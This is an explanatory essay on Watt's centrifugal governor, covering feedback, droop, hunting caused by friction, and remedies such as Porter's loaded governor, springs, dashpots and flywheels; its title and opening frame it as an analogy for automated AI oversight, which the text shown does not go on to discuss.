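# Watt's governor, hunting, and the risk of overshoot in automated AI oversight

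## What did Watt's governor do?

A centrifugal governor senses an engine's speed and adjusts its supply of power to keep that speed nearly constant. James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton first put one on a steam engine around the end of 1788, and within a few years its pair of whirling balls had become a symbol of the steam engine. But many later engines with governors of this kind repeatedly sped up and slowed down, because each correction carried the speed too far. Companies that build artificial intelligence now use automated systems to measure how their models behave and to intervene when the behaviour departs from a standard, and those systems may have the same fault. To judge whether they do, one has to know how a governor works and then how it fails.

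### One change of load

In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell defined a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its velocity nearly uniform "notwithstanding variations in the driving-power or the resistance". The resistance is the load, such as millstones or a row of polishing wheels driven by one shaft. The driving power comes from steam, whose pressure also varies.

In Watt's version, the engine turns an upright spindle. Two arms hang from the top of the spindle, each with a heavy ball at its end. Two lower links join the arms to a sleeve, a collar that slides up and down the spindle. A lever connects the sleeve to the throttle valve in the steam pipe.

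Suppose a workshop disconnects half its machines. The engine still receives as much steam as before but has less to drive, so it speeds up, and so does the spindle. The balls swing outward. Since they hang from arms of fixed length, they also rise, pulling the sleeve up. The lever partly closes the valve, less steam reaches the cylinder, and the engine slows. When the workshop reconnects the machines, the engine loses speed, the balls sink, the sleeve drops and the valve opens.

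A steam engine also has a flywheel, which evens out the jerks within each cycle. The engineering textbook chapter *Governors* explains that the flywheel has no control over the engine's average speed when the load changes. The governor controls that speed but has no effect on the jerks.

Engineers call this arrangement a feedback loop, in which a measured result (the speed) changes the action (the flow of steam) that produces the next result. Watt had no such word for it, because radio engineers coined "feedback" only in the twentieth century. The historian Otto Mayr (1970), in *The Origins of Feedback Control*, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's description of it as controlling a system "by reinserting into it the results of its past performance". A feedback loop must measure the thing it controls, and Mayr describes a device that did not. In 1745 Edmund Lee patented windmill sails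 that tilted out of the wind whenever a strong gust overpowered a counterweight. They restrained the mill in high winds, but nothing in the mechanism measured the mill's speed, so it would not have slowed a mill that raced because its stones had run out of grain.

The *set point* is the value the loop is meant to hold, here a chosen engine speed. On a simple Watt governor, it depends on the lengths of the arms, the gearing between engine and spindle, and the way the lever meets the valve, not on a dial setting. The *gain* is how large a correction the loop makes for an error of a given size. The gain is low if one extra revolution a minute closes the valve by a twentieth of its travel, and high if it closes the valve halfway. A mechanic can change the gain by moving the lever's pivot.

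*Lag* is the time between a change in the system and the full effect of the correction. An engine takes time to slow down after the valve turns, because steam already past the valve keeps pushing the piston and the flywheel carries its momentum from one stroke to the next. The balls and sleeve also have inertia.

That inertia can also carry the sleeve past its intended position, so the valve closes too far and the engine's speed drops below its set point. This is *overshoot*, a correction that takes the system past its set point. The balls then fall, the valve opens too wide, and the speed may climb too high again. If each swing is smaller than the last, the engine soon settles and the swings do little harm. If the swings persist, the engine is *hunting*, repeatedly overshooting in both directions.

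*Damping* is whatever opposes the swings and makes them die away without moving the set point. Maxwell suggested fixing a vessel of thick liquid to the revolving shaft. At a steady speed the liquid turns with the vessel and has no effect, but when the shaft speeds up or slows down, the liquid lags behind the change and resists it. He added that the oil in a machine's bearings already provides some damping. Whether an engine settles or hunts depends on how gain, lag and damping combine, and engineers and mathematicians took most of the nineteenth century to work out the mathematics.

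### The height of the cone

To find how far the balls move for a given change of speed, we can start with the cone that the arms sweep out as they whirl. Let *h* be its height, measured from the level of the balls up to the point where the line of the arms meets the spindle. Let *r* be the distance of each ball from the spindle, *m* its mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and ω the spindle's angular speed in radians per second.

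Two forces compete to turn each arm about the top of the cone. The centrifugal force on the ball, *m*ω²*r*, swings the arm outward and acts with leverage *h*. The ball's weight, *mg*, pulls the arm back in and acts with leverage *r*. The ball stays at one height when the two turning effects are equal:

*m*ω²*r* × *h* = *mg* × *r*

Both *m* and *r* appear on each side and cancel, which leaves

*h* = *g*/ω²

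If *N* is the speed in revolutions a minute, this height is about 895/*N*² metres. At 60 revolutions a minute the cone is 25 cm high. Raising the speed to 61, an increase of less than two per cent, shortens the cone and lifts the balls by 8 mm. A lever can easily pass that much movement on to a valve.

The balance between weight and centrifugal force sets the height of the balls, which shows how the actual speed compares with the right one. The machine has no separate part for making this comparison.

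The cone's height varies inversely with the square of the speed, so the device is much less useful on fast machinery. At 300 revolutions a minute the cone is only 1 cm high, and the same proportional rise in speed lifts the balls by about a third of a millimetre. *Governors* gives this as the reason the plain Watt type is so insensitive at high speeds.

The result doesn't depend on the mass of the balls, so lead balls and wooden balls settle at the same height at the same speed. Mass would hardly matter if a governor only had to show the speed on a scale, but it has to move a sleeve, a lever and a valve, all of which resist, and the force available to move them depends on the mass of the balls.

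The same textbook chapter calculates the force the governor exerts on the sleeve. Suppose the speed rises by a small fraction *c* while someone holds the sleeve down. If each ball has weight *w* and the sleeve weighs almost nothing, the sleeve pushes upward with a force of about 2*cw*. Once released, it rises, and the force falls to zero as it reaches its new position, so the average force over the movement is *cw*. For 5 kg balls and a speed one per cent too high, that average is the weight of 50 grams, which is very little for moving the valve gear of a steam engine. Balls twice as heavy would double the force but come to rest at the same height. Adding a weight *W* to the sleeve also increases the average force, to *c*(*w* + *W*).

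### Why the speed did not quite come back

The law of the cone also limits how well the governor can hold a speed. Each speed gives one height of the balls, and each height gives one opening of the valve, so the engine can hold a given valve opening at only one speed.

Suppose the workshop now adds machines and leaves them running. The engine needs more steam for as long as they run, so the valve has to stay wider open. This requires the balls to stay lower, which they do only if the spindle turns more slowly. If the engine returned to its old speed, the balls would rise to their old height and the valve would return to its old opening, which admits too little steam for the new load. If the valve needs about 17 mm of ball movement to go from its light-load opening to its heavy-load opening, then by the formula above, an engine that runs at 61 revolutions a minute under the light load will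 settle at 59 under the heavy one.

This small lasting difference is called *droop*. It is separate from hunting, because an engine with droop can still settle smoothly, at a slightly different speed for each load.

Maxwell put the point into an equation. In slightly simplified notation, let *v* be the actual speed and *V* the normal one, *P* the driving power and *R* the resistance, *M* the machine's moment of inertia (how hard it is to speed up or slow down), and *F* the strength of the correction for each unit of error in speed. Then

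*M* × (rate of change of *v*) = *P* − *R* − *F*(*v* − *V*)

When the engine has settled, its speed no longer changes, the left side is zero, and

*v* = *V* + (*P* − *R*)/*F*

So if the driving power permanently rises, or the load permanently falls, the speed stays higher. Raising the gain, *F*, shrinks this droop but never removes it, and raising it past some point makes the engine's speed oscillate.

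For this reason Maxwell, following the engineer William Siemens, called such regulators "moderators rather than governors". The complaint was common. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* reports that, in the language of the time, Watt's device could only moderate, not regulate. Bennett's *A Brief History of Automatic Control* explains that it gave exact control of speed at only one operating condition, worked over only a small range of speeds, and needed careful maintenance. An error of one revolution a minute is tolerable in a corn mill but not in a telescope that has to follow a star across the sky, and astronomers were among the people who later took governors most seriously.

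The name "governor" stuck to Watt's device in spite of Maxwell, and nearly everyone still uses it.

### Where the device came from

Watt did not invent the centrifugal governor, nor did he think he had, though popular accounts often credit him with it. Christiaan Huygens had designed a clock around a whirling pendulum in the seventeenth century, and millwrights turned such pendulums into regulators.

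Millstones tend to move apart as they turn faster, which makes the flour worse. Eighteenth-century British millwrights therefore built "lift-tenters", mechanisms that pressed the stones together harder as the speed rose. Robert Hilton designed one in 1785 that measured the speed with a fan, whose draught pushed against a movable baffle. Two years later Thomas Mead patented a mechanism that used two sets of whirling pendulums instead. One set worked the lift-tenter, and the other reduced the area of the windmill's sails when the mill ran too fast and increased it when the mill ran too slowly. Mayr counts the sail control as genuine feedback because the area of the sails affects the speed that the pendulums measure. The lift-tenter adjusted the pressure on the stones to suit the speed, but it was not meant to correct the speed.

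Boulton and Watt built the Albion Mill in London to show off Watt's rotary engine, which could turn a shaft, whereas earlier steam engines had only worked pumps. To supervise the mill they hired John Rennie, who was 23 and had just finished training under the Scottish millwright Andrew Meikle. When Boulton visited in May 1788, he found a lift-tenter at work there, which Mayr presumes Rennie had installed. In a letter that Bennett dates to 28 May, Boulton enthusiastically described to Watt its lead weights, which flew outward as they turned and worked a lever.

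Watt saw that the same weights could work a steam valve. By November he and his colleagues had designed what they called a "centrifugal speed regulator". The first one went onto an engine at Boulton's factory in Birmingham, around the end of the year according to Mayr and early in 1789 according to Bennett. The engine, which survives, drove 43 metal-polishing machines for 70 years, according to the Science Museum Group's *Rotative Steam Engine by Boulton and Watt, 1788*. It is called the "Lap" engine because this kind of polishing was known as lapping.

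Watt's contribution was to connect a known speed sensor to the steam supply of an engine. He regarded this as merely a new use for the centrifugal pendulum and did not patent it. By Bissell's account, there was little left to patent because Mead had essentially covered the device already. The partners instead asked their first customers to keep the governor out of public view, but a competitor's copy appeared in 1793, and over the next ten years the governor spread throughout England.

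## Why did governors begin to hunt?

The usual explanation is that engines became faster. A Watt governor worked well enough on a slow mill engine, but on a faster one it over-corrected, repeatedly opening and closing the steam valve. Speed did matter to governor builders. The publisher's description of Hannavy's *The Governor* links more than a hundred British patents to faster machinery and a growing demand for precision.

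This explanation combines two separate faults. The balls of a Watt governor hardly move on a fast spindle, as a direct result of the speed, so the governor corrects too little. Hunting occurs when the corrections are too large or come too late. It has other causes, and friction is one of the best documented.

### A fast spindle moves the balls less

The table gives the height of the cone, *h* = *g*/ω², at four speeds, and how much the height falls when the spindle turns ten per cent faster.

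| Spindle speed (revolutions a minute) | Height of the cone | Change for a 10% rise in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 248 mm | 43 mm |
| 100 | 89 mm | 16 mm |
| 200 | 22 mm | 3.9 mm |
| 300 | 10 mm | 1.7 mm |

Firgelli's *Watt Pendulum Governor*, an engineering supplier's guide, uses the same relation to get 62.1 mm at 120 revolutions a minute, which fits between the rows for 100 and 200. It also warns that the relation gives only the position where the balls settle and cannot predict droop, hunting or stability.

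If nobody alters the linkage, a ten per cent error at 300 revolutions per minute moves the valve only about 1/25 as far as it would at 60, so the gain is lower. Low gain produces a large droop, but it doesn't make the speed swing back and forth. The table therefore counts against the usual explanation, at least in its simple form. Besides, a faster engine need not have a faster spindle, since a mechanic can gear the spindle down.

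Higher speed could lead to hunting indirectly, through friction. Suppose the mechanic restores the lost movement with a different lever, so that 1.7 mm at the balls moves the valve as far as 43 mm did before. A lever that multiplies movement by 25 also divides force by 25. For the same percentage error, the balls pull no harder at 300 revolutions than at 60, so only a twenty-fifth of the old force reaches the valve. If the valve is stiff, the error has to grow much larger before the valve moves.

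### One cycle of hunting

*All About Engines*, a popular book from 1918, explains the term "hunting". A sensitive governor tends to oscillate once disturbed, so it always seems to be "hunting" for variations in the engine "which do not really occur".

Bissell lists three problems that became apparent as governors spread in the early nineteenth century. The governors could not remove the offset (or droop), they responded slowly to a change of load, and friction in the mechanism could make them hunt. The list does not include fast engines or governors that responded too quickly.

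In *Governors and the Governing of Prime Movers*, Trinks (1919) uses the term "detention by friction" for the range of speeds over which the sleeve stays still even though the speed is changing. Trinks, a professor of mechanical engineering who tested most of his theories on engines that were giving trouble, found that under average conditions this range could be as wide as four per cent of the running speed. The range, as a fraction of the running speed, equals *F*/*P*, where *F* is the force needed at the sleeve to overcome friction and *P* is the governor's strength, the force needed to hold up the sleeve when the spindle is not turning.

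In one of his examples, the strength is 250 pounds and the spindle turns at 300 revolutions a minute. If the speed drops to 297, the governor pushes on its sleeve with a force of 5 pounds. If friction is also 5 pounds, the sleeve can stay where it is at any speed between 297 and 303.

In this simplified example, which ignores droop, the workshop now disconnects some of its machines. The engine receives more steam than it needs and speeds up. At 301 and 302 the valve does not move, because the force on the sleeve is still below the 5 pounds needed to move it, and the surplus power goes into the flywheel. Just above 303 the sleeve starts to move. Friction is usually lower between moving surfaces than between surfaces at rest, so the force on the sleeve now exceeds the friction and the sleeve jumps. The momentum of the balls, sleeve and lever carries them past the position that suits the new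 load, and the valve closes too far.

The engine does not slow down at once, because some steam is already past the valve. In a compound engine, which uses the same steam in one cylinder after another, that steam still has to drive the next cylinder. The speed may go on rising for a moment and drive the balls out further. Then the shortage of steam takes effect and the speed falls back through 300. The valve should be opening again by now, but friction holds the sleeve up until the speed is below 297. The sleeve then drops too far, the engine takes in too much steam, and the speed begins to climb again, even though the load has changed only once.

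This cycle also appears in the general theory of machines with friction. *Stick-slip and convergence of feedback-controlled systems with Coulomb friction* (2020) analyses controllers that add up past errors. While a part sticks, the accumulated correction grows until the part breaks away, and the repeated sticking and slipping can become a lasting cycle. Watt's governor does not add up past errors, but the engine has a similar effect, because surplus steam keeps raising its speed while the valve is stuck. But sticking does not always lead to endless cycles. According to *On convergence analysis of feedback control with integral action* (2023), their persistence can depend on whether the system's natural response is mainly an oscillation or mainly a smooth decay, and they can sometimes occur in a system that does not overshoot.

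Trinks's chapter on repairs describes friction as a "very prolific" cause of "racing", his other word for hunting, in machines that had already been in service for months or years. As a test, he suggests that the operating engineer work the governor up and down by hand, pushing equally hard each way, to keep it from sticking. If the racing stops, friction was the cause. He also mentions other causes, such as oil leaking out of the damping cylinder, or a linkage that no longer shuts off enough steam at light load after a repair. In all these cases an engine can begin to hunt without running any faster than before, which the usual explanation cannot account for. However, Trinks was writing about the machines of his own day, so his experience does not show how often friction was to blame in 1840.

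He also calculated how friction affects the size of the swings in a relay governor, a later type in which the balls only switch on a motor or other source of power that moves the valve. Let *q* be the range of speeds over which friction holds the governor still, and *p* the droop between no load and full load, both as fractions of the running speed. Let *T*ᵣ be the time the motor needs to move the valve through its whole range, and *T*ₛ the time the engine would need to reach full speed from rest under its full driving force. The speed then keeps swinging through a range of

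(*q*/2*p*)² × *T*ᵣ/*T*ₛ

With a droop of two per cent, a *T*ᵣ of 1.5 seconds and a *T*ₛ of 8 seconds, a *q* of one per cent leaves a swing of 1.17 per cent. Doubling *q* quadruples the swing to about 4.7 per cent.

### Dry friction and oil

Friction takes energy out of motion, but it can still keep a machine swinging because of when it acts. Static friction is strongest while the sleeve is at rest, when the correction should begin, and the friction drops once the sleeve is moving and needs to be restrained.

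A piston moving through oil meets viscous resistance of roughly *b* × *v*, where *v* is the piston's speed and *b* depends on the thickness of the oil and the size of the passages it flows through. This resistance is zero at rest, so a small force can start the sleeve moving. As the sleeve speeds up, the resistance grows and removes the momentum that would have carried it too far. Like Maxwell's vessel of liquid, the oil does not change the engine's final speed. Trinks points out that too much resistance of either kind delays the governor's response to a change of load and lets the speed error grow.

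His analysis covers several kinds of dry friction. Friction that is equally strong at rest and in motion will damp a governor "after a fashion", but only if the governor has a minimum amount of droop. Even then, the speed keeps fluctuating under a constant load. Damping with oil requires no minimum droop. Friction that is greater at rest than in motion "will not do at all", because the swings grow until the sleeve hits one of its stops.

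Some of the friction inside a governor does behave like the drag of oil. As the balls move outward, they must travel faster around a wider circle to keep up with the spindle. The arms or guides therefore press sideways on each ball with a force of 2*m*ω*v*, where *m* is the ball's mass, ω the spindle's angular speed and *v* the ball's outward speed. This pressure and the friction it produces are both proportional to *v*.

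Shaking can have the same effect. Trinks attached an unbalanced revolving weight to the collar of an ordinary Watt governor. The governor moved in jerks as its speed changed when the weight was at rest, but almost all the sticking disappeared when the weight revolved fast. For the same reason, objects creep across a nearly level table when someone raps on it. A steady force *Q* too weak to overcome the friction *F* can still move a vibrating sleeve by 2*Qs*/*F* in each complete vibration, where *s* is the distance the sleeve shakes each way. Doubling the force therefore doubles the sleeve's speed, as it would in oil.

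This helped Trinks explain a disagreement from the 1870s. The Russian engineer Ivan Vyshnegradskii had concluded that stable governing was impossible without an oil brake. Practical engineers did not take him seriously, because many of their governors worked well without one. As *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021) explains, Vyshnegradskii had derived his stability conditions from simplified equations that left out dry friction. The engineers' governors had plenty of dry friction, and Trinks thought that belts, badly cut gears and jolts from the valve gear often shook the governors enough to make this friction damp them as oil would. Vyshnegradskii was right that a governor needs damping, but on a rough engine the damping did not always have to come from an oil brake.

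### What changed in the engines

Stiff valves, light flywheels and high gain all make hunting more likely. Several changes in nineteenth-century engines may have contributed to it, but some are much better documented than others.

Steam power undoubtedly grew. Lienhard (1994), in *I sell here, Sir, what all the world desires to have--POWER*, counts fewer than 500 Watt engines in the late eighteenth century. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie's chapter *The Record of the Steam Engine* puts Britain's steam power at 9.2 million horsepower in 1888. But a national total does not show how much the typical engine had grown.

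Many histories of control also mention that Britain had about 75,000 governors by 1868. *The birth of the global stability theory* instead refers to Watt governors on about 75,000 steam engines "in England alone", a figure taken from an earlier work, and says that unstable running and accidents were common. The number of governors is not the same as the number of engines, because some governors controlled water wheels and some engines did not need a governor. Trinks explains that locomotives and ships' engines could largely do without one because the resistance they work against rises with their speed. The figure is at least possible. Dividing Carnegie's 9.2 million horsepower among 75,000 engines gives about 120 horsepower each, but his total is for a date twenty years later, and the calculation checks only the order of magnitude. The figure is best treated as an unverified estimate of the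 number of governors, and it does not show how many of them hunted.

The evidence on valves is thinner. An American patent, *Improvement in governors for steam-engines*, states that friction in valves and valve rods had made large governor weights necessary. The inventor had a remedy to sell, and so had reason to emphasize the fault, but the claim makes mechanical sense because heavier balls push harder, though they also need more damping to stop them.

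It is widely accepted that engines ran faster, but decade-by-decade figures for ordinary factory engines are hard to find. It is even less certain whether flywheels became lighter relative to engine power. A heavy flywheel limits how far the speed can drift while the valve is stuck or the steam is still on its way. Trinks's calculations for dry friction show that heavier rotating parts, relative to the engine's power, allow a governor to work with less droop and remain stable. Lighter flywheels would therefore have made hunting more likely, but this is an inference from mechanics, not a recorded trend.

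Better workmanship made joints less likely to stick, but accurate gears and smooth-running turbines also removed the shaking that had freed older governors when they stuck. On engines whose valve gear pushed back on the governor in a regular rhythm, a governor with very little friction could swing violently in time with the pushes. The remedy was to add friction, usually "much to the dismay of the designer" who had tried to get rid of it, Trinks remarks.

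The demand for a steadier speed has a clearer link to hunting. By the middle of the century, builders regarded droop as a defect and began to look for an *isochronous* governor, one that would hold the same speed at every load. Trinks dates the parabolic governor to about 1850 and crossed-arm governors to the 1860s. An isochronous governor balances at only one speed, whatever the height of the balls. Without friction, even a slight speed error will push the sleeve to the end of its travel if it lasts, so the gain is in effect unlimited. The parabolic governor worked perfectly on a test block, but on real engines operators found such governors "worthless because they caused perpetual hunting and racing". Their inventors had studied the governor as a separate mechanism and paid little attention to how the engine would respond.

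Many people blamed quickness instead. Trinks quotes the 1905 edition of the mathematician Edward Routh's dynamics textbook, which gives the defect of a governor as "that it acts too quickly". Trinks disagreed, because the main improvements in regulation had come from making governors act more quickly. A quick governor can begin to move the valve while the error is still small, and need not move it too far. When the American engineer Charles Porter set out to stop an engine from hunting in 1858, he made the governor turn faster.

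## How did weights, springs and dashpots stop the hunting?

Porter first encountered hunting on a machine of his own, a stone-dresser with six hammers of about 200 pounds each, which he describes in *Engineering Reminiscences Contributed to "Power" and "American Machinist"* (1908). A steam engine drove a camshaft at 300 revolutions a minute, and the cams lifted the hammers one after another, so the load on the engine was constant. But the governor kept moving a short distance up and down, and the engine ran alternately too fast and too slow. The speed varied by about 12 per cent, and each swing took 6 seconds, or 30 revolutions of the machine.

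The swings in speed left ridges in the stone, because the hammers struck harder and cut deeper at higher speed. The ridges were about 4 inches apart and a fiftieth of an inch deep, and Porter had to employ three or four stone-cutters to chisel them off. He was writing fifty years later, but his figures are consistent, since the table carrying the stone advanced 0.133 inch per revolution, or about 4 inches in 30 revolutions.

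Porter tried changing the steam pressure, then changed the pulleys so that the engine ran faster while the governor kept its old speed. Neither had any effect. Three experts told him to get a larger engine and a much larger flywheel, which would carry the crank past its dead centres (the two points in each turn where the piston cannot push it round) and give the governor time to act. Porter was not persuaded. The machine already ran too fast with the valve only partly open, so the engine was big enough, and a swing lasting 30 revolutions had nothing to do with dead centres.

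He looked instead at the two joints at the top of the governor's spindle, about 4 inches apart, through which the spindle drove the arms round. The driving force pinched the joints' broad faces together, and the governor could not move until the speed had changed enough to overcome the resulting friction, "and then it moved too far". This is the stick-and-jump cycle of static friction. On the experts' advice he fitted a yoke that pushed the arms round from a point close to the balls, but it hardly helped. He reasoned that the yoke pressed more lightly than the joints had, but further from the axis, so friction held the governor back about as much as before.

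### Small balls, high speed and a heavy weight

Porter got his next idea from an engineer's pocket book. Centrifugal force grows with the square of the speed, and his governor turned at only 50 revolutions a minute. At 300 revolutions, six times as fast, a 1-pound ball would pull outward as hard as a 36-pound ball did at 50. He thought a small ball would be much easier to drive.

But high speed also flattens the cone, so Porter's governor had a heavy central weight that slid up and down the spindle. Porter first drew the weight hanging below the sleeve, then turned it upside down and put it between the arms at the suggestion of a machinist, John McLaren.

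Suppose that the upper arms and the lower links are equally long and meet on the axis of the spindle. When the balls rise by 1 cm, the central weight rises by 2 cm. Lifting a mass *M* by 2 cm takes as much work as lifting 2*M* by 1 cm, and the two balls share that work, so each ball behaves as if it had to lift an extra mass *M*. The extra load pulls the arms inward but adds nothing to the centrifugal force on the balls. The balance of turning effects becomes

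*m*ω²*r* × *h* = (*m* + *M*)*g* × *r*

which gives

*h* = ((*m* + *M*)/*m*) × *g*/ω²

With 1-pound balls and a 35-pound central weight, the first factor is 36. This exactly cancels the effect of turning six times as fast, so the cone returns to its old height.

| | 36-pound balls at 50 revolutions a minute | 1-pound balls at 300, no weight | 1-pound balls at 300, 35-pound weight |
|---|---|---|---|
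| Height of the cone | 358 mm | 10 mm | 358 mm |
| Rise of the balls for 1% more speed | 7 mm | 0.2 mm | 7 mm |
| Push on the sleeve for a 1% error | 0.72 lb | 0.02 lb | 0.72 lb |

The 36 pounds is a calculated equivalent, and the balls on the old governor may have weighed something else.

Porter also replaced the two pinching joints with a single joint 6 inches long at the top of the cone. The driving force now acted near the ends of this joint, with 50 or 100 times the leverage of the friction at its pin.

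When he started the engine with the new governor, the trouble "absolutely vanished". Under a constant load the sleeve stood as still as if screwed to the spindle. When he threw the load off, the weight rose promptly but gently to a higher position and stayed there. *Scientific American* published a description on 9 October 1858.

### Which change worked?

Porter had changed the balls, the speed, the load on the sleeve and the joint together. For fifty years he gave the credit to the joint. He supposed the joint would have made 36-pound balls at 50 revolutions work just as well, but he "never tried the experiment". While revising his memoirs, at over 80, he changed his mind and credited the high speed. He argued that the centrifugal force that moves the sleeve grows with the square of the speed, while the force that drives the balls round through the joint does not grow. Friction in the joint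 therefore matters less as the governor turns faster.

The 1882 edition of Rankine's *Manual of the Steam-engine*, a standard British work, explained the governor without mentioning friction. The central weight makes the cone taller at a given speed, so a smaller proportional change of speed moves the valve by the same amount, which means the weight reduces droop. Porter quoted the passage and called it absurd. Bennett gives the governor's high speed as another reason for its success, because the speed let it develop more force to work the valve.

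Rankine's manual and Bennett both describe real advantages, but the table suggests that neither explains what happened to the stone-dresser. A loaded governor has less droop and pushes harder than an unloaded one turning at the same speed, but it has the same height, droop and push on the sleeve as one with 36-pound balls at 50 revolutions a minute. Friction is therefore the most likely explanation, as Porter always believed, though his account gives no way to separate the effect of the joint from the effect of the speed.

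His later argument is partly right, though it goes too far, since air resistance on the balls grows with speed. When the engine's speed changes, the joint has to speed up or slow down the balls, and for a given percentage change this takes a force proportional to their mass times their speed. One-pound balls at 300 revolutions need a sixth of the force that 36-pound balls need at 50. The central weight also had to be spun up, as the experts had objected. Porter later cut the weight in two so that most of it no longer had to follow each change of speed, but he could see no difference.

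Trinks thought binding in the top joints could be useful, because the sideways pressure on them as the balls move outward can provide "a very effective damping action", though it often causes rapid wear. That pressure vanishes when the balls stop moving outward, but Porter's pinch came from driving the balls round and was there even when the sleeve was still.

The central weight adds controlling force but doesn't damp the governor. It presses down equally hard whether the sleeve is rising, falling or at rest, so it takes no energy out of a swing. If friction at the sleeve is a quarter of a pound, a governor with 1-pound balls and no central weight would stick over a range of about 25 per cent of its speed. Adding a 35-pound weight cuts the range to 0.7 per cent, but it also gives the governor more mass to start and stop.

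Porter's governor seems to have both turned faster and corrected the engine sooner, though the first does not guarantee the second. He sold one to a mill near Boonton, New Jersey, that rolled steel rods for gimlets. With the mill's previous governor, the engine had slowed under each rod before the governor could act, and the men could put only one pass through the rolls at a time. With Porter's they could put through two or even three, and the rods were still red hot at the end. Porter was the seller, so this evidence is hardly neutral. Still, if his governor had stopped hunting only by responding slowly, the mill would have run worse.

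### The Burden engine

Porter remembered only one dissatisfied customer. A Mr. Winslow of Troy, New York, had put the governor on a second-hand Burden engine. The engine was much too large for its work, so its owners ran it at 25 revolutions a minute instead of the 50 it was built for. Winslow complained that the governor dropped to its seat every time the crank passed a dead centre.

Porter suspected that the governor moved this way because the engine really was slowing almost to a stop twice in each revolution, although the motion looked like hunting. To show this, he disconnected the governor from the valve and controlled the steam by hand. The governor still rose and dropped on every stroke. Hunting would have stopped once the governor could no longer affect the engine, because it needs the whole feedback loop.

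The problem was that the flywheel was turning too slowly. At half speed, a flywheel stores only a quarter as much energy, so the same unevenness in the work of each stroke causes a percentage change in speed about four times as large. The governor measured these changes correctly but should not have acted on them, because they reversed before adjusting the valve could help. Porter told the owners that they might find another governor that would work on such an engine, but that they had better send his back.

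A heavier, slower governor would have been steadier on this engine. For the related problem of governors shaken by rhythmic forces from the valve gear, Trinks recommends using mainly mass, with a limited amount of friction, to keep the vibration small. He also warns against putting much of that mass outside the governor proper, because this slows the governor and lets the speed vary widely when the load suddenly changes. Making a governor less sensitive to speed fluctuations within the stroke therefore tends to delay its response to changes of load.

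### Springs

A spring can pull the balls inward as strongly as a heavy weight while adding very little mass. Thomas Pickering, who ran the power plant of a Connecticut factory, tried this in 1861 because he found his weight-loaded governor sluggish. According to the hobby magazine Farm Collector, he made his first spring governor from three croquet balls mounted on hickory springs about 16 inches long. The lower ends of the springs were fixed to the spindle and the upper ends to a loose sleeve. When the balls flew outward, the springs bowed and drew the sleeve down, which began to close the valve.

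He patented the design in 1862. It had no joints, so it avoided the joint friction that had troubled Porter. William Hartnell's spring governor followed in 1872. According to the website of Pleasley Colliery, a former English coal mine, the Hartnell type was compact, sensitive and suited to high-speed engines, and was originally meant to adjust the timing of the expansion valve. This valve cuts off the steam partway through each stroke. Changing the cut-off leaves less steam between the valve and the piston than closing a throttle further up the pipe, so it also shortens the lag in the engine.

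The spring mainly affects force and the governor's own lag, because a light mechanism with a strong spring starts and stops quickly. Like the central weight, the spring provides no damping, because it stores energy as the balls move out and returns it as they move back. The equations of motion in *Hopf Bifurcations in a Watt Governor with a Spring* (Sotomayor, Mello and Braga, 2008) separate the spring force, which depends on the position of the balls, from friction, which depends on how fast they are moving.

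Springs also let a builder choose the droop. Porter designed a spring governor for ships, which could not use his weight-loaded one because it had to stand upright. The balls of the marine governor balance when

*m*ω²*r* = *kx*

where *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *x* its compression. If *x* grows in the same proportion as *r*, the balls balance at the same speed in every position, and the governor has no droop. In Porter's example the balls move out from a circle 10 inches across to one of 15 inches, while the compression grows from 2 inches to 3. Both increase by 50 per cent.

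A small turn of the adjusting nut upsets this match. With an initial compression of 1.8 inches instead of 2, the spring force grows by 56 per cent over the same travel, and the outermost position balances at a speed 1.8 per cent higher than the innermost, a difference called droop. With an initial compression of 2.2 inches, the force grows by only 45 per cent, and the outermost position balances at a lower speed than the innermost. Once the balls begin to move outward while the speed is steady, the spring cannot hold them, and they run to the stop. Porter adjusted his governors to be "as nearly isochronous as we thought expedient consistent with stability of position".

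An operator could cause hunting by accident. Trinks lists tightening a spring to make an engine run faster among the causes of hunting in machines that had previously run well. He recommends a stiffer adjusting spring to restore the droop lost by tightening.

The marine governor worked very well on the steamship *New York* in 1861, where engineers had been closing the throttle by hand whenever the screw rose out of the water. Then shipowners adopted compound engines, in which the receiver between the cylinders held enough steam to make the engine race even after the governor had shut the valve. Improving the governor could not remove this delay, because it was in the engine, and by Porter's account the use of marine governors "entirely ceased".

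### Dashpots and flywheels

A dashpot is a cylinder containing a piston linked to the governor. When the sleeve moves, the piston forces oil or air through a narrow passage, which produces viscous resistance. The dashpot is the only remedy described here whose main effect is damping. Maxwell proved that such resistance could make an unstable governor stable.

Porter knew of only one case in which his own governor needed a dashpot, and hunting was not the reason. At the Otis steel works in Cleveland, the governor dropped hard onto its seat when a mass of steel struck the rolls, and jumped just as hard to the top when the steel left them. The manager, Samuel Wellman, suggested a cylinder with air trapped at each end, which would cushion the governor at its limits and let it move freely between them. Porter specified a diameter of 4 inches, but his superintendent insisted on 8. The shop made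 the piston to Porter's size, but so loose that air leaked past it and it met no resistance before striking the end. Porter had another foreman make a piston that fitted, and the next day it stopped softly at both ends of the same cylinder.

Oil dashpots needed just as much care. Besides leaks, Trinks warns of air in the cylinder and oil that is too thin, either of which can start an engine hunting after months of good running. Closing the oil passage increases the damping, but it can overheat the oil and, like any excess resistance, delay the governor.

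A heavier flywheel changes the engine instead of the governor. It adds inertia, so a given surplus of power raises the speed more slowly. For a relay governor whose motor moves the valve at a constant rate, Trinks's analysis gives the size of the first swing in speed after a sudden change of load. As a fraction of the running speed, it is

½ × *Z*² × *T*ᵣ/*T*ₛ

where *Z* is the fraction of full load added or removed, and *T*ᵣ and *T*ₛ are again the motor's time to move the valve through its range and the engine's time to reach full speed. Suppose half the load disappears, *T*ᵣ is 2 seconds and *T*ₛ is 10 seconds. The speed rises by 2.5 per cent. Doubling the inertia of the flywheel and everything that turns with it doubles *T*ₛ and halves the rise to 1.25 per cent. A motor that moves the valve twice as fast has exactly the same effect, because only the ratio of the two times matters.

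So Porter's experts had a better case than he admitted. A larger flywheel gives a governor more time to act, and it would probably have reduced the stone-dresser's swings. But the joints would still have stuck, and Porter would have paid for a lot of iron that only hid the fault.

### The cost of removing droop

Sotomayor and colleagues give a condition for stability that brings several of these remedies together. In their model of a steam engine with a spring-loaded Watt governor, the speed settles after a small disturbance if

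(*bI*/*m*) × η > 1

Here *b* is the viscous friction in the governor, *I* is the inertia of the flywheel, *m* is the mass of each ball, and η, a measure of droop, is the change in the engine's settled speed per unit change in load. The condition is equivalent to the one Vyshnegradskii found for the governor without a spring, and like his, it leaves out dry friction.

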